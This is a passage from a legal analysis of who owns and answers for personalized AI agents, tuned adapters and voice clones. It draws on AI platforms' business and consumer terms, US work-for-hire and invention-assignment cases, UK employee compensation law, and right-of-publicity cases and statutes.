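Business terms usually distinguish the customer's inputs, the outputs, and the service itself. A tuned adapter does not fit neatly into any of these. The customer did not supply it, and it is not a reply to a request. OpenAI gives business customers "only a limited right to use the Services" and no ownership of them. ConductAtlas also found this clause in the version dated January 1, 2026. On ConductAtlas's reading of OpenAI's privacy commitments to businesses, only the customer that made a tuned model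 can use it, and OpenAI keeps the training files until the customer deletes them. The customer therefore has exclusive use of the adapter but does not hold it and may not own it.

Google Cloud's terms were more explicit in 2024, as reproduced in *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, a Japanese commentary. Google claimed no ownership of adapters that customers made for other companies' models, except for any earlier Google intellectual property in them. For tuned versions of its own models, it promised customers "sole access". Google also told customers they could delete their adapters at any time.

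Sole access stops competitors from using the adapter, but it does not let the customer take it elsewhere. Even a downloaded copy would be little use without the base model, and OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their main commercial models.

A tuned model also lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and customers' tuned versions will stop working the same day. From January 6, even existing customers cannot start new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform. A company that tuned GPT-4o on an expert's memos therefore cannot tune a newer OpenAI model in the same way. OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna as a replacement, so the company would have to supply the expert's style through the prompt. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep the old model running.

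Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, invited these customers to bring their training data and tune again there. It listed March 31, 2027 as the retirement date for one version of GPT-4o, only eleven weeks after OpenAI's date. Customers who move this way take their data but not the weights.

Personal components made of text are much easier to move. If a model writes a style profile or a skill file during a conversation, the result is output, and the user can copy it into another company's product. Keeping the source documents and any training examples made from them helps an agent outlast one supplier. Another option is to tune a model with publicly downloadable weights and keep the files for both the model and the tuning.

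The companies also differ in what they delete when the contract ends. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promises to delete customer content within thirty days unless the law requires it to keep the content. Anthropic destroys a business customer's confidential information on request, except for backups and legally required copies. Under Google's 2024 terms, deleting a tuned model also deletes the tuning files. Deletion does not remove briefings that clients have already received or end a shared GPT's licences. Legal rights to erasure are separate from these promises.

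### When the account belongs to an employer

Under OpenAI's business terms, the customer is the company that signed up, and the people who use the account are its "end users". The clause in which OpenAI agrees that the customer owns the output gives no rights to an employee, even one who typed every request. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to read, share and remove employees' content, and can suspend their access. OpenAI leaves the employer to obtain any consent needed from staff.

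The employer can also take over an account that the employee opened. If someone signs up with a work email address, OpenAI may add the account to the employer's business account, after which the administrator can read its content and lock the employee out. Anthropic has a similar rule. Both companies give notice first, but may not if the employer has already warned staff that it may monitor and control such accounts. Someone who has spent a year teaching a personal assistant their habits could lose access to it because they registered with a work address. Using a private email address avoids this problem, although the employer may still have rights in any work documents uploaded to the account.

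The person an agent imitates may have no account with the platform. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms settle ownership only "as between" the company and its customer, so they do not decide a dispute between the customer and anyone else. If a manager uploads a colleague's emails to make an agent, the colleague has not agreed to those terms and keeps whatever rights she has against the employer. She generally cannot enforce the employer's promise to the platform that it had permission to use the emails, because she is not a party to that contract. She can complain to the platform, which may suspend a customer that broke its terms.

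### Who answers for harm

The platforms make the account holder responsible for what an agent does. Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can send communications and make purchases for a user, who is responsible for what the agents do and share, including any payments, and must supervise them as closely as the task requires. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise make the user responsible for every action Claude takes on the user's instructions. These clauses divide responsibility between the platform and its customer, but a third party whom the agent defames or deceives has not agreed to them and can sue anyone the law allows.

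Individuals can recover little from the platform for their own losses. OpenAI limits its liability to what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic's limit is six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Where the law allows such limits, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. A single mistaken order by an agent with access to a bank card could cost more than that.

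OpenAI and Anthropic also indemnify paying business customers, meaning they promise to cover claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property. The exclusions are especially important for a personalized agent, because OpenAI does not pay if the customer had no right to use the fine-tuning files, and Anthropic does not pay for claims that arise from data the customer supplied. If an adapter reproduced a page that an analyst wrote for a previous employer, and that employer sued, the current employer would probably have to cover the claim alone. If the previous employer also sued the platform, the current employer might have to reimburse the platform too.

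A customer can also lose this protection by editing the output. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply to modified output, while Anthropic excludes only claims that arise from the modification. Human rewriting that creates copyright in part of a briefing may therefore remove OpenAI's indemnity for the rest.

OpenAI gives no indemnity for Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. A customer who described a well-known presenter closely enough to get a recognisable imitation would face the presenter's claim without OpenAI's help.

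| Question | Personal ChatGPT and Claude accounts | Business accounts | Voices and faces | Shared GPTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | OpenAI, January 1, 2026; Anthropic, October 8, 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 text, with the ownership clauses unchanged in 2026; Anthropic, June 2025; Google, 2024 | OpenAI, November 13, 2026 | OpenAI, November 13, 2026 |
| Who gets the output? | The user gets the platform's rights, "if any" | The customer, from OpenAI and Anthropic; Google "won't claim ownership" | OpenAI does not assign speech from ChatGPT voice conversations | The person using the GPT, except for the builder's own content |
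| What licence does the platform keep? | It may train on content unless the user opts out | Mainly what it needs to run the service; Google may use free-tier data | OpenAI may use shared likenesses to operate and promote its services | An irrevocable licence over the whole GPT |
| Who controls tuned weights? | There are none; memories and instructions stay in the account | The platform holds them; only the customer may use them | ElevenLabs keeps the clone and does not allow downloads | There are none; OpenAI stores the instructions and files |
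| May others use the clone? | The user may not share the account | Staff, and clients through the customer's own software | Sora users may remix a cameo inside the service | Anyone with whom the builder shares it |
| What survives? | Each company's privacy policy governs deletion | OpenAI deletes content within 30 days, and Anthropic on request | A licence to remix does not extend outside OpenAI's services | The licences continue after removal |
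| Who answers for harm? | The user | The customer, apart from some intellectual property claims | The customer; OpenAI gives no indemnity for Prompt-to-Voice | The builder |

The date for Anthropic's business terms comes from ConductAtlas.

### How much a court would enforce

These companies also restrict how customers use output. OpenAI, for example, forbids using it to develop competing models. The rule could matter to a customer that cannot export its adapter, who might instead have the tuned model write thousands of sample briefings and train another company's model on them. It is unclear whether a model that writes one analyst's briefings competes with OpenAI.

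Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that platforms could enforce many such restrictions in court. A copyright licence works because the owner could otherwise forbid the use. Model output is mostly uncopyrightable, and model weights may be purely functional, so the platform may have nothing to license. It can still argue that the customer broke a contract, but some American courts refuse to enforce contracts against copying that copyright law allows, because they hold that federal copyright law displaces such contracts. Terms that forbid competing with the platform may also conflict with antitrust law and public policy.

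Even a valid contract does not bind strangers, who may train a model on a briefing that a customer has posted online. Henderson and Lemley also point out that, by 2024, developers had suspended some accounts but none had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of these terms. They thought good test cases existed, such as people using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent, which its licence forbade. The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence than the legal argument, since a company may avoid suing its users for commercial reasons.

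Courts have reached different results on similar terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence against a man who had copied telephone listings from a CD-ROM, although copyright did not protect the listings. In May 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a claim by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts, partly because copyright law displaced X's contract claims. The second ruling is more relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic because both chose California law for most customers. But it concerned posts that X's users had written and published, and a court might be more willing to hold a paying customer to a promise about output made for that customer.

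The same question arose again in June 2025, when Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic over the collection of Reddit users' posts and relied partly on its own user agreement. A broad ruling that copyright law displaces such terms would help AI companies gather training data but weaken their own restrictions on output.

Henderson and Lemley's argument does not affect the assignment of output, because a platform needs no copyright to give up whatever rights it has. It also does not weaken a platform's control over access. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools that posed as its own coding software, without needing a court order. A platform can probably close an account or retire a model, but it is less clear that it can control a briefing already in circulation. The argument may also work against customers. If a large model's weights are too functional for copyright, the same is probably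 true of a small adapter. A company that tunes an open model on an expert's work may therefore have to protect the adapter by keeping it secret.

Suppose Ines's employer built her agent through a business account with OpenAI. Between those two companies, the employer owns the briefings and may sell them. Ines is not a party to the contract, so she gets nothing from it, but it also doesn't take away any rights she has against her employer. If the employer tuned GPT-4o, the agent will stop working on January 14, 2027, and the 600 reports and emails will be worth more than the adapter, because the employer needs them to build a replacement. If Ines or a caller on the recordings sued over the use of their words, OpenAI's indemnity would probably not help, because the employer assured OpenAI that it had the right to use the material. Ines has more control over her voice, because a professional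 ElevenLabs clone of it may be in an account that her employer does not control.

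## Deciding what belongs to an employer

A platform's terms may give the output to the company that opened the account, but employment law determines what the company owns as against its own staff, with separate rules for copyright and for inventions. Under both sets of rules, a court identifies the work or invention, asks who made it, and decides whether it belongs to that person or to the employer. These rules are hard to apply to personalized agents because the person modelled often made neither the agent nor its output, but only wrote the emails and reports that other people used to build the agent.

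### Works made for hire

Under the US Copyright Act, the author of a work is normally the person who created it. The exception is a work made for hire, whose legal author is the employer or, in cases the Act lists, the party that commissioned it. The employer owns the copyright from the start unless the parties have agreed otherwise in writing.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). In 1985 a Washington charity for homeless people wanted a modern Nativity scene showing a homeless family huddled on a steam grate. It asked James Earl Reid, a Baltimore sculptor, to make it. Reid donated his labour, and the charity paid up to $15,000 in costs. They signed no contract and never mentioned copyright. The charity's members visited Reid as he worked. He wanted to show the family's belongings in suitcases or shopping bags, but they insisted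 on a shopping cart. When the two sides disagreed over a plan to take the sculpture on tour, each registered the copyright.

The trial court ruled for the charity because it had conceived the idea and directed enough of the work to get what it wanted. The Supreme Court disagreed. A work can be made for hire only if an employee prepares it within the scope of employment or a client commissions it from a contractor. A commissioned work qualifies only if it falls into one of nine categories, such as translations, compilations and contributions to a collective work, and both parties sign a document calling it a work made for hire. Sculptures are not among the nine, so the charity had to show that Reid was its employee.

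To decide whether Reid was an employee, the Court looked at the hiring party's right to control how the work was done, along with a dozen other factors, none of them decisive. They include who supplies the tools, where the work takes place, how long the relationship lasts, whether the hirer can assign more projects, and how the parties handle benefits and tax. Reid had used his own tools in his own studio for less than two months, and apart from the deadline he chose his own hours. The Court found that he was an independent contractor despite the charity's detailed instructions. It wanted people to know in advance who would own a work, which they could not do if ownership depended on how closely the client ended up supervising it.

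Most office workers are clearly employees, so the harder question is usually whether a piece of writing fell within the scope of the job. Courts generally ask whether the job included that kind of work, whether the employee did it mainly during working hours and at the workplace, and whether she meant it at least partly to serve the employer. An analyst's reports and emails to clients easily meet this test. A message she sends a colleague about her sick father probably does not, though it may be in the same mailbox that the company feeds into the agent.

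A consultant on contract is closer to Reid's position. If she signed nothing, she probably owns the copyright in the reports her client paid for, and the client has permission to use them for the purpose it bought them for. It is unsettled whether that permission covers using them to personalize an agent, so a client that does this takes a risk that an employer using its employee's reports does not.

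The rule gives an employer little ownership of the output because it puts the employer in the place of a human author, and text that no human wrote has no such author. In the 1,000-word article from the copyright check, the employer would own the passages copied from its staff's reports and the words its editor rewrote, but not the 550 words the agent wrote.

The personal component needs its own answer, which depends on how somebody made it.

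| Personal component | Who or what makes it | What work made for hire gives the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | Software copies documents that staff wrote | The copyright in those documents, and perhaps in an employee's selection of them |
| Style profile or skill file | An employee writes it, or a model does | The whole text if an employee wrote it, but only the human edits if a model did |
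| Memory | The assistant writes notes during use | Probably nothing beyond any of the employee's own sentences that the notes repeat |
| Adapter | An engineer runs training software | Doubtful, because software sets the numbers; the employer owns any training code its engineer wrote |
| Voice clone | A cloning service processes recordings | At most the recordings, because a voice is not a work of authorship |

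A company that pays a freelancer to write the skill file needs a signed assignment. The file is unlikely to qualify as an "instructional text", one of the nine categories of commissioned work that can be made for hire, because the Copyright Act limits that term to works prepared for publication and for use in systematic teaching.

### Assigning inventions in advance

The default for inventions is the opposite. In the United States, an invention belongs to the inventor even if she made it at work, and an employer that wants to own it usually needs her agreement. Most companies get that agreement on the first day through an invention assignment clause, a contract term that transfers an employee's inventions, often including future ones, to the employer, though whether the clause works can depend on its verb tense.

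Mark Holodniy's case shows why. When he joined Stanford as a research fellow around 1988, he signed a form saying he would "agree to assign" his inventions to the university. His supervisor then sent him to Cetus, a small California company, to learn its technique for copying DNA. To get in, he signed a visitor's form saying he "will assign and do[es] hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of his access. Over nine months there, he and Cetus employees devised a way to measure HIV in a patient's blood. Stanford tested the method and obtained three patents, and Roche bought the relevant part of Cetus's business.

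Stanford sued Roche over the patents in 2005, and Roche replied that it was a co-owner. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, agreed. It read Stanford's form as only a promise to assign rights later and the Cetus form as an assignment, so Cetus already had Holodniy's rights. The U.S. Supreme Court then considered a different question, whether a statute on federally funded research automatically gave universities ownership of their staff's inventions. In *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche* (2011), the Court held that it did not, and that employment alone does not give an employer title to an employee's inventions. The Court did not review the Federal Circuit's reading of the two forms.

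In 2021, the Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning to a university bylaw in *Omni MedSci, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* Under the University of Michigan's bylaws, patents from work that the university supported "shall be the property of the University". A professor there had assigned patents to his own company, which sued Apple. Apple argued that the university already owned the patents, but the court held that the bylaw described an intended result and did not transfer anything. The university's invention report form used the words "hereby assign", which would have transferred ownership.

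The difference could matter to an engineer who licenses a twin of herself on the side. Suppose she has promised to assign her inventions to her employer, and later accepts a twin service's terms, which say that she "hereby assigns" anything she invents while using it. Under the reasoning in Holodniy's case, the service could own her share of an invention that the employer thought it had secured years earlier. Neither clause transfers anything if the agent devised the invention alone.

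### How far a clause can reach

Courts have long been wary of contracts that claim everything a person may ever invent. In *Aspinwall Manuf'g Co. v. Gill* (Circuit Court, D. New Jersey, 1887), Justice Bradley called such an agreement "a mortgage on a man's brain", a phrase that a later court used in *Consolidated Railway Electric Lighting Equipment Co. v. United States*. Bradley upheld the narrower contract before him, in which an inventor had sold his patent for $12,000 together with any improvements he later made to it.

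Guth, a chemical engineer, had signed a much broader agreement, with no limit on time or subject. If he had moved to another laboratory, he would have had to give his old employer the discoveries he made there. The Seventh Circuit's *Guth v. Minnesota Mining & Mfg. Co* (1934) found those provisions contrary to public policy because they would effectively shut him out of other jobs. A clause claiming "any AI system reflecting the employee's knowledge, whenever made" would face a similar objection.

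Under section 2870 of California's Labor Code, an employer cannot use an assignment clause to claim an invention that an employee developed entirely on her own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secret information. The protection does not cover inventions that relate to the employer's business or its anticipated research, or that result from work she did for the employer. Employers must tell staff about the rule in writing.

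Section 2870 does least for people who want to own an agent that does their job the way they do. If an analyst in California builds an agent at weekends on her own laptop and personalizes it on her cooking blog, the section probably protects her ownership, assuming a court would treat an agent as an "invention" at all. If she personalizes it on her gas market reports, it relates to her employer's business and results from her work there, so she loses the protection. The reports may also contain trade secrets.

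Some employers also use holdover clauses to claim inventions made after the job ends. Armand Ciavatta, an engineer at Ingersoll-Rand, had agreed to assign anything he conceived within a year of leaving if it was attributable to his work there and within the company's business. While employed, he submitted thirteen ideas for mining technology and instrumentation, five of them for supporting mine roofs. The company pursued none. It later put him in charge of manufacturing its own successful roof support, a split steel tube, and fired him in June 1979.

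That summer, while installing a light fixture at home, Ciavatta thought of a closed, elliptical tube that would do the same job. He patented it, put his savings into it, and borrowed more than $125,000. By June 1985 he had sold about $270,000 worth. Ingersoll-Rand cut its price and sued for the patent. The trial court found that Ciavatta had taken no secrets but still ruled for the company, because everything he knew about underground mining came from his job there.

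An appeals court reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the reversal in *Ingersoll-Rand Co. v. Ciavatta* (1988). According to Lexplug's summary of the case, a holdover clause is enforceable only if it is reasonable, which courts decide by weighing the employer's legitimate interests against the hardship to the employee and the public interest. In *The Story of Ingersoll-Rand v. Ciavatta*, Fisk considers the decision just as significant for the wider law on contracts that restrict former employees.

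California is stricter about what employers can claim. Richard Alleshouse managed a surfing attraction for Wave Loch, a maker of water-park rides. His contract assigned to the company, with no end date, any invention that his work suggested or that was "in any way connected" with its business. He left on August 3, 2012, began a notebook of product ideas the next day, and filed for his first patent with a business partner ten weeks later. Wave Loch's successor won at trial, but in *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020) the Federal Circuit held the clause void under a California statute that forbids contracts restraining people from their trade. Both sides accepted that Alleshouse had conceived the inventions after leaving and had used no confidential information.

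The ruling is limited because no California appellate court had decided the point, so the federal judges were predicting state law, and because the company had not argued in time that a narrower clause could survive. Still, both cases favour a worker who leaves with her experience, takes no files and builds a new agent from what she writes afterwards. Neither helps a worker who takes the old adapter or document store, which is a matter for trade secret law.

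Holdover clauses do little for the employer that keeps the agent, because they cover what the former employee makes after she leaves, and she makes none of the agent's later output. Ordinary assignment clauses have the same gap. Ciavatta's contract covered what he might "make, conceive, develop or perfect", and Alleshouse's was similar. That wording includes a skill file that an analyst writes about her own methods, but not an adapter that the IT department trains on her mailbox, because she made only the emails. The employer may not need the clause to own the adapter, since its engineers made it and it can own their work, but it cannot cite her signature on the clause as permission to imitate her.

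### When the contract is silent

If an employee signed no assignment, or a court refuses to enforce the one she signed, older rules apply, including one about people hired to invent. In 1915 William Peck agreed with an axle company to "devote his time to the development of a process and machinery". He earned $300 a month for about a year and eight months, plus a bonus of $10 for every percentage point by which the machinery cut direct labour costs, which came to $660. He then patented the invention in his own name and argued that the company had only a personal right to use it.

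In *Standard Parts Co. v. Peck* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court required Peck to hand over his patent. He had done only what a company engaged and paid him to do, so the result belonged to that company, which could transfer it when it sold its business.

Nine years later, in *United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corp* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court showed how narrow that rule is. Francis Dunmore and Percival Lowell worked in the radio section of the Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, mainly on radio for aircraft. Nobody had asked them to improve household receivers, and that subject belonged to another group. In 1921, out of curiosity, they worked out how to run a receiver on ordinary house current without the hum. They did the work in the laboratory, where their chief let them perfect the device. The government wanted the patents, but the Court left them with the inventors because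 general employment in a field of research is not the same as being hired to make a particular invention.

The government did keep a shop right, which is an employer's right to use, without owning, an invention that an employee made with its resources. The U.S. Supreme Court based this right on fairness. Because the employee had used the employer's time, equipment and materials, the employer could keep using the invention without paying, but could not stop the inventor from licensing it to others. The right belongs to that employer and, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey, cannot be transferred.

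These cases apply well to some personalized agents. A company might take a complaints specialist off her normal duties for six months and pay her to write down how she handles difficult customers, so that an agent can do the same. That is close to Peck's bargain, and the company would have a strong claim to the resulting skill file even without a contract clause. Another employee might decide on her own to build an agent of herself, using the office account and office files during slow afternoons. Her position resembles Dunmore and Lowell's, so the employer could probably keep using the agent without paying her, and she could build another for herself as far as confidentiality allowed.

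The analogy fails in the most common case, where the employer builds the agent from an employee's ordinary work. She wrote reports as part of her job and invented nothing, so there is no patent for the employer to demand or for a shop right to limit. The contributions to an agent also differ from those to a radio circuit. The employer supplied the files, the software and the salary, but the agent is useful partly because it copies her way of explaining things, which she may have brought from earlier jobs. Neither decision provides a way to divide these contributions.

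The hired-to-invent rule and the shop right apply to an agent's output only when a person conceived it. If an agent delivers a valve design it found in an engineer's notebooks, the court would ask whether her job was to invent valves. Neither rule affects who owns a market briefing, because it contains no invention.

### Compensation in the United Kingdom

British law favors employers more on ownership, since under the Patents Act 1977 many employees' inventions belong to the employer from the outset, without an assignment. But it can be more generous to employees on money, because they can claim a fair share in the rare cases where the patent turns out to be of "outstanding benefit" to the employer.

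Professor Shanks worked from 1982 to 1986 for the Unilever company that employed the group's British research staff. While there, he conceived an invention that his employer transferred to the parent company for £100. According to Kluwer Patent Blog's *Shanks v Unilever* (2019), Unilever later received £19.55 million from seven sets of licences and about £5 million from selling the patents. Shanks applied for compensation in 2006. The official who heard the claim refused it in 2013, finding that the sums were not outstanding for a business of Unilever's size. Two courts also rejected the claim.

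Shanks won in the UK Supreme Court's *Shanks v Unilever Plc and others* (2019). The judges looked at what the whole group had earned, so the £100 transfer did not limit the benefit they counted. They then compared that benefit with what Unilever made from other patents out of the same research company, rather than with its total sales. They put Unilever's net benefit at about £24.3 million and Shanks's fair share at 5 percent, or roughly £1.2 million. An allowance for inflation during the delay brought the award to £2 million. Shanks had asked for 10 to 20 percent. The court refused because Unilever had negotiated the licences without him and he had done what it employed him to do, according to Allen & Overy's *UK Supreme Court awards Professor Shanks £2m compensation*.

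This is the closest the cases come to a royalty for an employee whose work still makes money after she leaves. Brennan expects staff to ask for royalties or payments per use when employers model them. The statute would rarely provide these, because compensation depends on a patent. A personal component is usually a text file, an index or a set of numbers, and a briefing is not patentable. British copyright law has no matching rule for employees, who don't own the reports they write at work or get a share of what the reports earn. The person modelled would have to negotiate for the money in her contract.

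### Agents that people build for themselves

Some commentators want workers to avoid the problem by owning their agents from the start. Sammartino (2026), in *The AI Mini Me*, compares such agents to the tools a tradesman brings to a job, and suggests telling employers, "If you employ me, you get access to my agents too." He also raises the difficulty that a personal agent improves by learning from the company's data, customers and processes.

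The comparison with tools is only partly helpful, because a carpenter's saw contains nothing from the last customer's house, while an agent's memory may hold client names and prices. If an employee stores her style profile separately from the firm's documents, she can take the profile and delete the documents when she leaves, but she can't separate the two in an adapter trained on both.

Owning the agent also does not make her the owner of what she produces with it at work. If she edits the agent's draft into a client report, her edits fall within the scope of her job, so the employer owns the copyright in them. Reid supplied his own tools, which was one factor pointing towards contractor status, but that factor would count for little for a salaried employee with a desk, benefits and a manager.

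Todd Carpenter, who runs the American standards body NISO, described his own case in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. He planned to train a model on his writing, well over a million words in more than 225 newsletter articles, about 100 blog posts and 67,847 sent emails. He thought that even if he used his own computer and AI subscription, NISO could claim copyright in most of the texts, forbid him to train on them, claim the finished model, and go on using it after he retired.

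An employer that owns the texts used to train a model can object to copying them, though the employee might argue that training is fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying. If the employer won an infringement case, it could ask a court to stop the use or order the copies destroyed. Owning the texts does not by itself make the employer the owner of a model that somebody else built from them. For that, it would need an assignment clause or proof that building the model was part of the employee's job.

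An assignment clause threatens a private agent more than the work made for hire rule does. Charles Tait Graves points out in a New York University intellectual property journal that these contracts can cover things employees create outside the workplace, where the work made for hire rule is more favourable to them. If an accountant writes a skill file on a Sunday for her own use, it may fall outside the scope of her job and so belong to her under copyright law. But her employer would own it if her contract covered anything "related, directly or indirectly" to the company's business. Ciavatta's contract used that language for inventions, copyrights and designs made during his employment. Anyone planning to bring an agent to a new job should list it in the contract as something she already owns.

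Universities complicate this further because their staff expect to own much of what they write. Under the University of Illinois's rules, as a librarian there described them to Carpenter, the university owns the intellectual property that employees develop in their work and anything developed "by anyone, including students and visiting scholars, using any University resources". Traditional academic works, such as course notes and scholarly publications, are exempt.

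A professor at Illinois could therefore keep the copyright in twenty years of lecture notes while the university claims the tutor agent she fitted to them on a university account, because the notes are a traditional academic work and the agent probably is not. The words "using any University resources" might cover a single session on a university computer. For patents, the decision about Michigan's bylaw suggests that a statement saying the university "owns" something may not transfer title without a signed assignment. The University of Wisconsin system has proposed owning scholarly works initially and then transferring them to their authors, while keeping a licence to use syllabuses. That licence could help an institution build a teaching agent, and Wisconsin faculty said they feared that AI might replace them.

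### Owning the emails and imitating their author

All these rules decide who owns existing work, but a person who has been modelled usually objects to the company producing new work in her manner. No court appears to have decided such a case between an employer and an employee. Andrew Bratt, an employment lawyer at Gowling WLG, wrote in 2026 that a former employee might argue that continued use of her twin exploits her "professional persona", and that the question was legally unsettled.

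The employer has a good but limited argument. It owns the copyright in the employee's emails, so it can copy them into a training set without asking her. Copyright does not protect a manner of writing, so she could not use it to object to an imitation of her style even if she owned the emails. Companies have also always learned from their staff's work, by turning a good report into a template or having a new recruit read a predecessor's files.

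An employer that owns the copyright in an employee's writing does not thereby gain the right to present new text as hers. A newspaper that owns a columnist's articles can reprint them under her name, but that copyright would not justify publishing someone else's new columns under her name. An employee's rights in her name and voice, and over her personal data, do not come from copyright, and she does not give them up by writing reports at work. Some statutes also require specific consent before a contract for someone's services can cover a digital replica. The employer's position is therefore strongest for an anonymous text agent and weakens once the agent signs messages or speaks as the employee.

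Employment contracts seldom help either side because few mention AI systems trained on how staff behave, as Brennan notes of British practice. Brennan thinks an employee who refuses to help build an AI twin of herself is unlikely to be in fundamental breach unless the contract clearly requires it, and that if the employer forces her, she could claim it drove her out. This protection is limited, since a company that already has her emails may not need her help.

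Ines is an employee, so her employer owns the copyright in the reports and in the emails she wrote for work, though probably not in any private messages among the 600 items. It also owns any of that text repeated in the briefings and whatever her colleagues rewrite. Its engineers, not Ines, built the personal component, so the employer can own whatever the law protects in it, and an ordinary invention assignment clause in her contract adds almost nothing. The hired-to-invent rule does not apply because her job was to analyse markets, and there is no shop right because there is no invention. If she were a freelancer with no written contract, she would probably own the reports and could challenge how the client used them. British law would not entitle her to compensation, because there is no patent. Owning her emails does not clearly entitle the employer to sell new briefings as hers, and the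 two hours of recorded calls add a claim over her voice.

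## Checking rights in voice and face

Owning a recording of someone's voice does not include the right to imitate the voice. Rights in voice and face come mostly from the right of publicity, which varies by US state. Newer statutes add rules for digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. All these laws let the person refuse a use or charge for allowing it, but they do not give her ownership of what the agent produces.

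### The sound-alike cases

American courts dealt with imitated voices long before voice cloning. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, was making nineteen television commercials set to popular songs of the seventies. It wanted the original singers, but Bette Midler's manager turned it down as soon as he heard the request was for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Several people who heard the commercial thought Midler was singing.

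The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture. The trial judge compared the defendants to "the average thief" but knew of no law against imitating a voice. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), holding that a company commits a civil wrong in California if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Midler had no claim under section 3344 of the state's Civil Code, its publicity statute, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. She later won $400,000, according to *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law.

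The next case involved Tom Waits, who has a raspy singing voice and publicly refuses to do commercials. Frito-Lay's agency wrote a radio commercial for Doritos inspired by one of his songs and hired Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits, to sing it. The agency's executive producer was worried and recorded a second version with another singer. The agency's lawyer warned that a lawsuit was likely, though he thought Waits would lose because the law does not protect a singer's style. Frito-Lay chose Carter's version, which ran on more than 250 radio stations in 1988.

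In *Tom Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's award to Waits of $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the use of his voice. It removed another $100,000 for false endorsement because that award compensated him twice. Both sides agreed that the law did not protect his style. The jury had to decide whether people who knew his voice believed they were hearing him, rather than a singer who reminded them of him.

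The same test would work for a voice clone, and a company that makes one from a person's recordings would struggle to deny that the imitation was deliberate. Most people would fail the test because they aren't famous. In Midler's case, the court did not hold that every imitation of a voice in advertising is unlawful. An analyst's forty clients may recognise her voice on the phone, but a court is unlikely to call it widely known.

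An inexact imitation can still lead to liability. Samsung once ran an advertisement with a robot dressed in a wig, gown and jewellery to resemble Vanna White, the game show presenter, and a jury awarded her $403,000. A company that slightly changes an avatar's face but keeps everything else that identifies the person takes a similar risk, at least if the person is famous.

### A veto over uses

Midler and Waits won money because companies had used their identities without permission, but neither gained any rights in the commercials. The court in Midler's case described the value of what Ford took as what the market would have paid her to sing in person, which is closer to an unpaid fee than to a share of Ford's sales.

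Suppose a company's agent writes a briefing and reads it aloud in an analyst's cloned voice. In the United States, probably nobody owns the copyright in most of the text or in the machine-made speech. If a publicity law applies, the analyst can stop the company from selling the audio. The company can still sell the briefing as text or in a stock voice, and she has no claim to the revenue. If she licenses her voice instead, she earns whatever the licence provides.

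A veto over the use of one's voice or face is worth most to people whose customers pay to hear or see them. A record label cannot easily replace a singer's voice, but a firm that sells gas forecasts can replace the voice that delivers them.

### Whom the statutes protect, and from what

Statutes fill some of the gaps that the sound-alike cases left. Tennessee passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in 2024. New York and California have older laws covering living people, and separate laws covering people who have died. The last row of the table covers the NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress.

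| Law | Whom it protects | What it covers | Uses that need consent | Form of consent | How long after death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Every individual | Name, photograph, likeness, and real or simulated voice | Advertising and selling, and making a voice or likeness available to the public | Prior consent | 10 years, then while commercial use continues |
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Living people | Name, portrait, picture and voice | Advertising and trade | Written | No protection |
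| New York, section 50-f | Performers and other personalities who lived in the state when they died | Name, voice, signature and likeness, and digital replicas of performers | Advertising and products, and some uses of replicas in performances | From whoever holds the rights | 40 years |
| California, section 3344 | Living people | Name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness | Products, advertising and selling | Prior consent | No protection |
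| California, section 3344.1, as amended by AB 1836 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | The same, plus digital replicas | Products and advertising, and replicas in films and recordings | Prior consent of the heirs or other holders | 70 years |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Every human being, living or dead | Digital replicas of voice and visual likeness | Making a replica available to the public | A signed and reasonably specific licence | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |

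None of the laws protecting living people requires fame, so an analyst has the same rights as a film star, though her damages will usually be smaller. California sets minimum damages of $750 if she can't prove a larger loss.

Tennessee's definition of voice suits clones best. It covers any sound that listeners can readily identify with a particular person, whether the sound is the actual voice or a simulation. It would therefore cover Hedwig's imitation of Midler, while California's section 3344 covered only Midler's own voice. Whether a clone counts as the person's own voice under section 3344 is less clear. The cloned person has a better argument than Midler did, because the system built the sound from that person's recordings and no second singer is involved, but the person never spoke the clone's sentences.

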